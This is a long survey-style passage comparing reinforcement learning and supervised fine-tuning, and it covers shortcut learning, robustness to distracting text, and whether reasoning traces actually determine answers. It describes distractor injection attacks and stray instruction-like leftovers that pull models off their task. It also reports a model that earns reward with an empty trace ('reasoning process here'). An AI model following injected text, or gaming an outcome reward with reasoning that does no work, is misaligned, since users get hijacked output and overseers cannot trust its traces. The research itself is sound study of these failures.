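Fu and colleagues examined whether RLVR can remove shortcuts that a model has already picked up from a teacher. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other developers had made from it with GRPO. DeepScaleR scored higher on both MATH500 and Math500-Noop, and the gap between its two scores was smaller. The gap was still large, so they suggest that the spurious correlations from distillation are partly irreversible.

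That goes further than the comparison allows. It covers one finished model, and more training, or training on problems with distractors, might have narrowed the gap further. Some of the remaining sensitivity may also predate distillation, but Fu and colleagues did not include the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They also measured only the gap for this pair, so no intervention tests support their statement that RLVR improved the distilled model's "causal alignment".

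Other research is mixed on whether SFT does damage that reinforcement learning can't repair. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on models that handle images and text, in which SFT made later reinforcement learning less effective. It also describes a case where bugs in the training software made more complicated methods look better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. After the researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best.

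Fu and colleagues' paper appears to be an unpublished manuscript, since it is formatted for an IEEE/ACM journal but the volume and issue numbers are blank. Nobody seems to have repeated its training runs. The nearest independent test is *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which reports that RLVR does not in general make a model's reasoning matter more to its answers. This conflicts with part of Fu and colleagues' results, as it fits their Instruct run better than their base run.

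### New rules for an old game

A better-known experiment, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), compares SFT and reinforcement learning on a shortcut that is easy to see. The task is a card game in which the player has to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king were all worth 10 during training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always stated the values, but a model could ignore that part of the prompt during training and still answer every question correctly.

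Their other task was finding a route through city streets. The model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues also changed what the images showed between training and testing. They trained on black cards and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested in cities around the world.

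Llama-3.2-Vision-11B first received supervised fine-tuning (SFT) so that it would answer in the right format. Training then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the scores under the new conditions.

| Change at test time | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
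| New card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) improved every score and SFT lowered every one. When the rules changed, most of the difference between them came from SFT's losses. In the text version of the navigation task, RL finished 90.5 points ahead of SFT, because SFT lowered the score by 79.5 points and RL raised it by 11.0.

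The two-strategy model helps to explain this. As long as a king is always worth 10, assuming so earns as much reward as reading the rule, so RLVR doesn't favor either strategy, and a model that starts out reading the rule can keep doing so. SFT, by contrast, makes the number 10 more probable each time a king appears in an example, whether or not the model has read the rule. This also fits Chu and colleagues' finding that applying RL to a model that had already had too much SFT didn't restore its performance under the new rules.

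So these results are good evidence that RL can avoid teaching a shortcut that SFT teaches, but they give little reason to think RL removes a shortcut the model already has. The method also differed from ordinary RLVR, because a checking program reported what was wrong after each attempt and the model could try again. With ten checks, RL raised the score on new card values by 5.99 points, but with one check the gain was only 0.48 points. In the GRPO runs by Fu and colleagues, the model got a single attempt and no feedback.

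### Is the problem SFT or its training data?

Later work has challenged the conclusion that SFT memorises. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse with other models, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. To show what the models had learned, they made a "fake" version of Sokoban in which the prompt gave new names for the moves but the program accepted only the old ones. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0% when it had to use the new names and 93% in the fake version. It could still solve the puzzles, but it kept using the old names despite the prompt.

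To break the shortcut, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with random words in every training example and explained the new words in the prompt. They also tried training on reasoning traces instead of bare answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban.

| Training | Original names | New names (average of three sets) | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
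| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91% | 88% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT on traces | 100% | 58% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT on traces, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 10% | 0% |

Varying the names removed the shortcut without reinforcement learning, because the model could no longer predict the right move without reading the prompt. Training an image classifier on photographs of waterbirds on land works the same way. Varying the names didn't help with harder puzzles, but adding reasoning traces did. With both changes, SFT beat RL on nearly every test, except that the Llama model did better after RL on a five-card version of the card game.

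However, the RL models in this comparison may have been weak. The one based on Llama-3.1-8B solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles with the original names, compared with 99% after SFT on traces. RL also seems to have trained on the fixed names. When both methods used fixed names, SFT on traces did slightly worse than RL on the new names in the table, though better on the harder puzzles.

The amount of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues used no long reasoning traces, which take longer to learn from. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics traces and tested it on other subjects. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside mathematics and become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%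 on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. On several tests, performance dipped before it recovered, so researchers who stopped training early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

Training on the same examples repeatedly improved the model's score. With the number of training steps held constant, the model scored 59.9% on the science questions after eight passes through 2,500 traces and 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. Repetition seems to have helped the model learn methods it could use elsewhere, even though we might expect it to encourage memorisation.

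These results are directly relevant to Fu and colleagues' comparison of distillation and GRPO, because both studies drew their problems from OpenR1-Math-220k. Training the distilled copy for a different length of time might have changed its NoOp gap. The copy's small size, only 3 billion parameters, may also have mattered. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from the same traces, or got worse, and tended to write longer responses. They think these models copy the look of the reasoning without learning the method. But Ren and colleagues measured accuracy on new subjects, not sensitivity to distractors, so their work doesn't show that a better-trained copy would have ignored the irrelevant numbers.

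RL and SFT also tend to get different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve question sets from other fields. GRPO, the RL method, generated eight attempts per problem, while SFT typically uses one correct solution. With one solution per problem, SFT did about as well as RL at mathematics but worse in the other fields. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000, removed most of the difference. Adding 98,000 wrong attempts, so that SFT had as many traces as RL had generated, removed the rest. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong attempts helped because they still contain correct steps.

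Some of RL's apparent advantage in generalising to other fields may come from better preserving the model's ability to follow the required answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on single traces from the larger Qwen3-14B. Guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model was probably failing to give its answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

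If the data explains so much, developers might get the benefits of RL by choosing better examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT data for models that handle images, to bring SFT's generalisation closer to that of RL. But the challenges to Chu and colleagues don't show that SFT can do without RL. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning traces from a model they had trained with RL on the same puzzles. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the SFT model that outperformed the RL model got 90% of its training traces from that RL model.

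## Distracting context and longer reasoning

The irrelevant conditions in Math500-Noop and GSM-NoOp are at most a sentence or two long. In everyday use, models often face far more irrelevant text, such as search results, old messages and the output of other programs. Results from tests with this kind of material conflict on whether reinforcement learning makes models harder to distract. Some tests also show that a model can do worse the longer it reasons.

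### Documents, conversations and look-alikes

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a benchmark called NoisyBench from eleven existing datasets. The datasets cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, alignment (such as avoiding social bias) and using tools to handle customers' requests. Each setting has 2,766 questions. In one setting they appear without a distractor, and in the other three they come with one of these:

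- a random document
- a random conversation between a user and a chatbot
- a "hard negative", which is a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it

The table shows what share of its average score each model lost. Lee and colleagues average the eleven scores with the harmonic mean, but the last column uses the arithmetic mean, calculated from the scores they list.

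| Model | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative | Hard negative, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 19.3% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 35.8% |
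| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score near zero can make it almost zero. With hard negatives, R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 10.2% to 0.8% on one of the customer-service datasets. This drop is the main reason the model's loss is 80.6% by the harmonic mean but 44.7% by the other average. The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", comes from this model's result.

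How much accuracy falls also depends on the task. With a hard negative, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME 2025. Misleading text seems to do more harm when the model has to find the answer in documents than when it can calculate the answer. DeepSeek-R1 is an exception, falling from 76.0% to 41.4% on AIME.

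Lee and colleagues also claim that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, but their examples come from the hard negatives. DeepSeek-R1's score on the social-bias questions fell from 93.0% to 33.7% with hard negatives, and only to 87.0% with a random document and 85.0% with a random conversation.

### Training on noisy problems

To see whether training helps, Lee and colleagues made a dataset in which a question may come with a distractor, a useful hint, both or neither. They trained three models on it by SFT and by GRPO. Most of the answers were free-form text that a program can't easily check, so they used another language model, gpt-oss-20b, to determine which ones earned the outcome reward.

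A further version of GRPO included a rationale-aware reward (RARE). The model earned this reward by copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning trace, and a judge compared that part with the correct passage. The next table shows the average scores with distractors present.

| Model and distractor | Original | Prompting | SFT | GRPO, outcome reward | GRPO, outcome reward and RARE |
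|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, conversation | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, document | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, conversation | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
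| Qwen3-30B-A3B, document | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, conversation | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(For Qwen3-4B with a random document, the published average after RARE is 55.5, but the eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.7.)

Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting and SFT don't make models meaningfully more robust, that reinforcement learning helps, and that RARE helps more. RARE beats the outcome reward in every row of their results. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models, the outcome reward added less than one point, and the total gain with RARE was at most 2.8 points.

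SFT clearly harmed the two Qwen models, which lost between 29% and 41% of their scores. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases abilities the model already had. The evidence that SFT harmed R1-Distill-Llama-8B is weaker. With a random document, its harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9 because its score on one dataset fell from 1.7% to 1.1%, but its ordinary average rose from 36.2% to 41.3%, almost as high as the 42.6% it reached with GRPO and the outcome reward.

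These scores also can't show how much of the gain comes from resistance to distractors, because they don't include the trained models' results on clean problems. Lee and colleagues report that RARE improved performance on clean problems too. A model that improves overall will score higher on problems with distractors even if they still reduce its accuracy by the same proportion.

### Why an outcome reward often pays a distracted model

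When Lee and colleagues read the traces, they found that models trained on outcomes alone often earned the reward without filtering out the noise. A model may already have the knowledge to answer, or may reach the answer after reasoning about the distractor for much of its trace. If the answer is wrong, the reward doesn't distinguish errors caused by the distractor from errors caused by missing knowledge.

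In the two-strategy model, the outcome reward favours filtering in proportion to how much distraction lowers accuracy. Suppose half of the traces filter out the noise and are right 80% of the time, while the other half don't and are right 60% of the time. The push towards filtering is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.05. Now suppose there is a second reward of 1 for finding the useful passage, which the filtering traces earn 90% of the time and the others 30%. The difference in average reward grows from 0.2 to 0.8, and the push from 0.05 to 0.2.

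This fits the training results, where RARE steadily reduced the share of distracted traces and increased the outcome reward. However, RARE needs training data in which the useful passage is already identified. Lee and colleagues had that information because they had written the hints into the data. An ordinary set of mathematics problems with final answers doesn't include it.

### OLMo 2 before and after RLVR

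Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the opposite in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*. They compared published versions of OLMo-2-7B from before and after its RLVR stage, adding unrelated tasks to the prompt to deliberately distract the model. They report that RLVR raised accuracy on problems without distractors but made the model more vulnerable to them.

The column headings in their table contradict the text and appear to be swapped. The developers' own report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), agrees with the text, giving 30.3% on the MATH problems before RLVR and 32.5% after it. These are the results with the headings corrected. MMLU-Redux is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

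| Distractor | MATH, before RLVR | MATH, after | MMLU-Redux, before RLVR | MMLU-Redux, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 32.5% | 49.3% | 49.6% |
| Arithmetic | 12.4% | 9.8% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Code | 31.4% | 29.0% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| Symbolic | 19.5% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| Competition mathematics | 17.4% | 14.0% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 13.8% | 9.6% | 6.3% | 0.9% |

The model did worse after RLVR than before it in all ten comparisons with a distractor. On MATH, it lost 38% of its clean accuracy before RLVR and 50% after, averaged over the five kinds of distractor. On MMLU-Redux, the average loss grew from 82% to 96%.

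The differences on MATH are small, at 0.7 to 4.2 points. The differences on MMLU-Redux are larger, but guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model that scores 1% has mostly stopped answering the question. The test therefore measures whether the model abandons its task for another one, whereas a model that subtracts five small kiwis is still trying to solve the original problem.

The clean MATH scores also match the developers' figures to the decimal. If Zhang, Xu and colleagues took them from the developers' report, the clean and distracted scores may come from different test set-ups, which makes the share of accuracy lost less reliable. A difference in set-up might explain why the earlier version apparently scored slightly higher with a code distractor than with none. It wouldn't affect the comparison between the two versions' scores with distractors.

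### What could explain the conflict

One difference is the training data. Lee and colleagues trained on problems with distractors, so the model could lose reward by getting distracted. The RLVR data for the OLMo 2 models consisted of mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, plus prompts that set constraints on the response. None of it was designed to teach the model to ignore part of a prompt. Rewarding the model for meeting every constraint might have made it more likely to carry out a stray task, though nobody has tested this.

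But a lack of noise in the training data can't be the whole explanation. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO on ordinary mathematics problems cut the NoOp gap of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by more than half. The distractors were irrelevant numbers, which didn't give the model an extra task. RLVR on clean problems could plausibly make a model better at identifying which numbers a solution needs but also more inclined to solve any problem it finds in the prompt.

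Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested a distractor that lies between these two. It looks like an instruction, but nobody put it there to mislead the model. In their benchmark, DistractionIF, the model must perform a task, such as translation, on a text that contains three leftovers from somebody's work, like "(revise this paragraph)" or "Output as JSON". A response passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and ignores all three leftovers.

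They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 examples of this kind. The pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and the text were in the same message, as in training. It rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, and from 63.4% to 66.3% when it came in a later message than the text. The model's scores on two standard tests of instruction-following also rose slightly, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore instructions.

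So reinforcement learning can teach a model to resist text that looks like an instruction. Su and colleagues rewarded the model for the fraction of five requirements it met, and three of the five were to ignore a leftover. Distraction therefore always lowered the reward, even if the rest of the response was good. We would expect this result from the two-strategy model, but it is a favourable case. The same process generated the training and test examples, and Su and colleagues didn't compare GRPO with SFT on the same data.

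Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain their result differently. They suggest that RLVR encourages a model to keep generating text, which also makes it persist with the distractor. This is doubtful for OLMo-2-7B, because its developers limited responses to 2,048 tokens during RLVR and heavily penalized any that didn't finish. That limit is about a sixth of what Qwen3-32B wrote on an average AIME problem.

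The experiments differ in training data, distractor type, model and reward all at once. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same problems with and without noise, then test each copy on both incidental and adversarial distractors.

### Longer reasoning on trivial questions

Trace length could still matter for models that do write long traces. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which such models do worse when they reason for longer. The simplest was a counting task in which the answer is always 2. The prompt starts with a statement such as "you have an apple and an orange" and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. One to five distractors, such as a statement about probabilities or a snippet of Python code, separate the two.

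They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways, which they call controlled and natural overthinking. In controlled overthinking, they told the model how much to reason, from not at all up to thousands of tokens. In natural overthinking, they let the model choose, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time when it reasoned little or not at all, and 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The drop appeared in both set-ups. With Python distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but it hardly changed when the experimenters asked for more reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was steadier in both set-ups, possibly in part because it wrote shorter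 traces than the other two.

The two set-ups support different conclusions, for the same reason that observing B = 1 differs from setting it. When a model chooses its own length, a distractor can make its response both longer and more likely to be wrong, even if the length itself does no harm. Asking for a longer trace is closer to an intervention, although the requests had only a modest effect on the actual length. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed only in the natural set-up, which is weak evidence that longer reasoning hurt it. The evidence for Opus 4 is stronger, because it also declined when the experimenters asked for more reasoning.

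The contrast was similar on logic puzzles. In the natural set-up, all the models were less accurate in their longer responses. When the experimenters controlled the length, the results were mixed. Opus 4's accuracy rose with a moderate amount of reasoning, then fell, and recovered at longer lengths. Puzzle difficulty may explain the pattern in the natural set-up, because a hard puzzle can lead a model both to keep revising its reasoning and to answer wrongly.

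Some of the evidence from NoisyBench has the same problem. Lee and colleagues found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models wrote more and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not explain the extra length. Lee and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, but a confusing distractor could increase length and lower accuracy without the length causing the errors. They also reused Gema and colleagues' counting task to examine attention, a measure of how much each earlier token contributes as the model computes the next one. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the distractor was much higher when its answer was wrong.

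Gema and colleagues noticed in the traces that models tried to use all the information in the prompt. The models would focus on a distractor, consider the simple answer, and then return to the distractor. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a similar tendency to explain why models subtracted the kiwis, and longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to do this.

A variant of the task points to recall instead. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resemble famous paradoxes but have trivial answers. One begins "In a room of n people", gives the 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The models often applied the solution to the birthday paradox instead of answering 1. Distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. A model that is robust to irrelevant text can therefore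 still be misled by a familiar opening, as the models in *The Riddle Riddle* were.

These results don't show that longer reasoning generally makes models easier to distract. Models stayed accurate however long they reasoned on GSM-IC (the older benchmark with irrelevant sentences), GSM8K and two other sets of arithmetic problems. Gema and colleagues had to construct new tasks to find the effect. Even on the counting task with mathematical distractors, o3 and o3-mini showed no clear decline in either set-up, and Qwen3-32B improved when asked to reason for longer.

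### Predicting students' grades

The counting task shows that a model got distracted, but not which feature it relied on. Gema and colleagues' other main experiment does show this. They took a public dataset about students' lives and asked models to predict each student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 10, from features such as hours of study, hours of sleep, physical activity and stress. They tested 500 students and measured the error as

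RMSE = √(average of (predicted grade − actual grade)²).

In this dataset, hours of study and grades have a correlation of 0.73, so study time alone accounts for about half of the variation in grades (0.73² ≈ 0.53). Several other features have little or no correlation with grades.

The researchers correlated each model's predictions with each feature to see which features it was using. When Claude Opus 4 answered without reasoning, its predictions followed study time fairly closely, which was a sensible starting point. As it reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study time less and sleep, activity and stress more, and they became less accurate.

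Sleep and stress are unusual spurious features because they barely predict grades in this dataset, whereas BERT's rule count and the color of a photograph's background do predict the label in their training data. The model therefore can't have learned the link from this dataset. It presumably relied on general knowledge that sleep and stress affect how well people learn, which is true of many students. Longer reasoning seems to have let the model consider more such factors and give each some weight. Study time isn't strictly a genuine feature either, since the dataset shows only that it predicts grades, not that it causes them.

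The trend was far from universal. When the experimenters controlled the length, these were the results without worked examples:

| Effect of longer reasoning on the predictions | Models |
|---|---|
| Worse | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini |
| Partly worse | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Flat or noisy | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, o3, QwQ-32B |
| Better | Qwen3-32B |

When the models chose how long to reason, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini clearly got worse. The difference between distillation and reinforcement learning doesn't explain the pattern, because every row of the table includes models trained with reinforcement learning.

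Gema and colleagues then added the features and actual grades of 8 or 16 other students to the prompt. Every model's error fell, and the length of the reasoning stopped making much difference for all of them except o3-mini. Opus 4's predictions stayed tied to study time however long it reasoned.

In the traces, models looked for the students most similar to the one in question and based the prediction on their grades, which suggests how the examples helped. This method works well even if the model never identifies which features matter, so the examples may have corrected the predictions without correcting the assumption about sleep and stress. Adding examples is still an easy remedy where suitable ones exist, though worked examples often didn't help on GSM-NoOp.

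### Distilled models and newer models

If distillation amplifies spurious correlations, noisy context should also hurt distilled models more than models trained with reinforcement learning. NoisyBench includes both DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on R1's traces. With hard negatives in the context, the distilled model lost 45% of its score on average and R1 lost 25%, but on AIME 2025 R1 lost more, 46% compared with 35%. With a random document, the distilled model again lost more, 24% compared with 8%. The distilled model is also far smaller than R1 and has a different base model, so its larger average loss is weak evidence about the effect of distillation.

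*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) compares the two kinds of model without using distractors. It reports that models trained with reinforcement learning rely more on reasoning for their answers, while distilled models tend to retrieve an answer from memory and explain it afterwards. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that distilled models depended more on words such as "wait". Both results suggest that answers depend less on the reasoning in models trained by imitation, but they don't show how a distilled model would handle an irrelevant document.

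The models Gema and colleagues tested are now dated, as are most of those in NoisyBench. Su and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones on DistractionIF, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. These generally did better than smaller open models, but the leftovers still affected all of them to some degree.

Within the Qwen3 family, the larger models did worse. Without extended reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues think larger models infer too much from the text, and so treat a stray note as a request from the user.

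They looked for the cause in perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. For each model, they divided the perplexity of responses misled by the leftovers by the perplexity of good responses. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest model and 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter one, so the bad responses were relatively more probable under larger models. GRPO raised the ratio for Qwen3-8B only from 1.45 to 1.51, although the pass rate rose by as much as 15.5 points. The ratio is therefore at best a rough guide to how a model will behave.

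Extended reasoning had no consistent effect on DistractionIF scores. It lowered them for the ordinary Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters but raised them for all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effect of this design from the effect of size. Size doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because one of the models that improved has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

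Reasoning training also appears to make vision-language models easier to distract. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) added irrelevant but plausible content to pictures without changing the right answer. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the model without reasoning training kept 92.1% of its accuracy, while the reasoning versions kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. The newer Qwen3-VL family showed a similar pattern. On the same 506 pictures, the reasoning models were on average 5.9 percentage points less likely to keep an originally correct answer. The comparison doesn't separate distillation from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

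## Whether the trained reasoning determines the answer

Tests with distractors and planted hints show what can mislead a model, but not whether it needed its reasoning trace to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, by researchers mostly at Stanford University, examines the second question and is the most direct challenge to the view that RLVR makes models answer from their reasoning.

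The Stanford researchers look for two properties in a trace. It is causally important if the model's answer depends on it, and sufficient if someone else could get the answer from it. A trace can have one property without the other. For example, a model might write out a perfect derivation after its answer was already fixed, or its answer might depend on a trace too vague for anyone else to follow.

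### Cutting the trace short

To measure causal importance, the researchers cut off a trace after its first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, and let p_T be the probability with all T tokens in place. The score is

causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities a and b,

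JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when a and b are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose we cut each of two traces at only four points, the last of which is the end of the trace. The table shows the probability of the original answer at each point.

| Model | 25% of trace | 50% | 75% | 100% | Causal importance |
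|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer in the trace | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Knows the answer almost from the start | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.004 |

For the first model, the four divergences are 0.531, 0.531, 0.147 and 0, which average 0.30.

The score also depends on how early in the trace the model reaches the answer. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 nine tenths of the way through, causal importance is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.48. If it jumps after one tenth, causal importance is 0.05, even though the answer depended on that first tenth. A model that derives an answer quickly and then checks it at length can therefore score much like one that had the answer before it started reasoning.

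To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini. This second model answers twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. If q is the question and t′ is the trace without its answer,

sufficiency = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise.

For example, one trace for a small sudoku contains only a plan to fill in the grid so that no row, column or box repeats a number, which doesn't help a reader who can't see the grid. However, a high score doesn't mean that the trace is complete or correct, since it requires only that the two answers match. The choice of second model made little difference, as scores obtained with GPT-4.1-mini on the same traces correlated with the original scores at 0.95 or more.

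### Forty kinds of puzzle

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles with checkable answers. The tasks include rotating matrices, sorting words, decoding ciphers and solving simple equations. The model trained on 20,000 examples of each task and could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. After training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved much, and the initial and final scores were correlated (0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency).

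Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. But 50 points isn't a firm boundary. The same training on the hardest level of the MATH problems raised accuracy by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and also raised causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

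The results for other models varied. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter version, causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally rose. Llama-3.2-3B also had low scores on many tasks. On futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, the model's entire trace at the end of training was "reasoning process here". It had learned to copy these words from the prompt, which used them as a placeholder for the reasoning.

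An outcome reward does nothing to prevent uninformative traces if the model can answer without them. The researchers also tried Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, on five tasks and found the traces just as uninformative.

To check whether the model needed a trace, they trained more copies of it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned finished 5.3 points behind the direct-answer models on average. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points ahead. This comparison is stronger evidence than the low scores alone, because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a trace that stops mid-sentence. It shows that reasoning was unnecessary for learning some of these tasks and valuable for others.

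### A few worked examples before reinforcement learning

The researchers next tested whether the model's reasoning had little effect on its answers because the model hadn't learned to reason about these puzzles. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, including matrix rotation, sudoku and counting the 1s in a binary number. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, with the final answers left out, and then ran GRPO as before. These are the approximate final scores, averaged over the eight tasks.

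| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. The smaller Qwen2.5 model also improved on both measures after imitating 8 or 64 traces.

Here a little distillation made the later reasoning matter more to the answer, although Fu and colleagues attribute spurious correlations to distillation. Under the two-strategy model, the reason may be that a few good traces can make a rarely attempted derivation common enough for RLVR to reinforce.

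The result doesn't show that distillation is harmless. These models were trained on at most 512 traces, which o3-mini had written specifically to be easy to follow, and then with reinforcement learning. Distilled reasoning models are typically trained on far more traces. Also, nobody tested whether the puzzle-solving models could ignore an irrelevant number.

### Paying the model to use its trace

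The researchers also tried adding one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + measure,

where the measure was either the causal importance of the attempt, estimated from ten cut points, or its sufficiency. This required no expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same.

A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace. To check for this, the researchers also scored the traces after removing any restatement of the question, and sufficiency had still improved.

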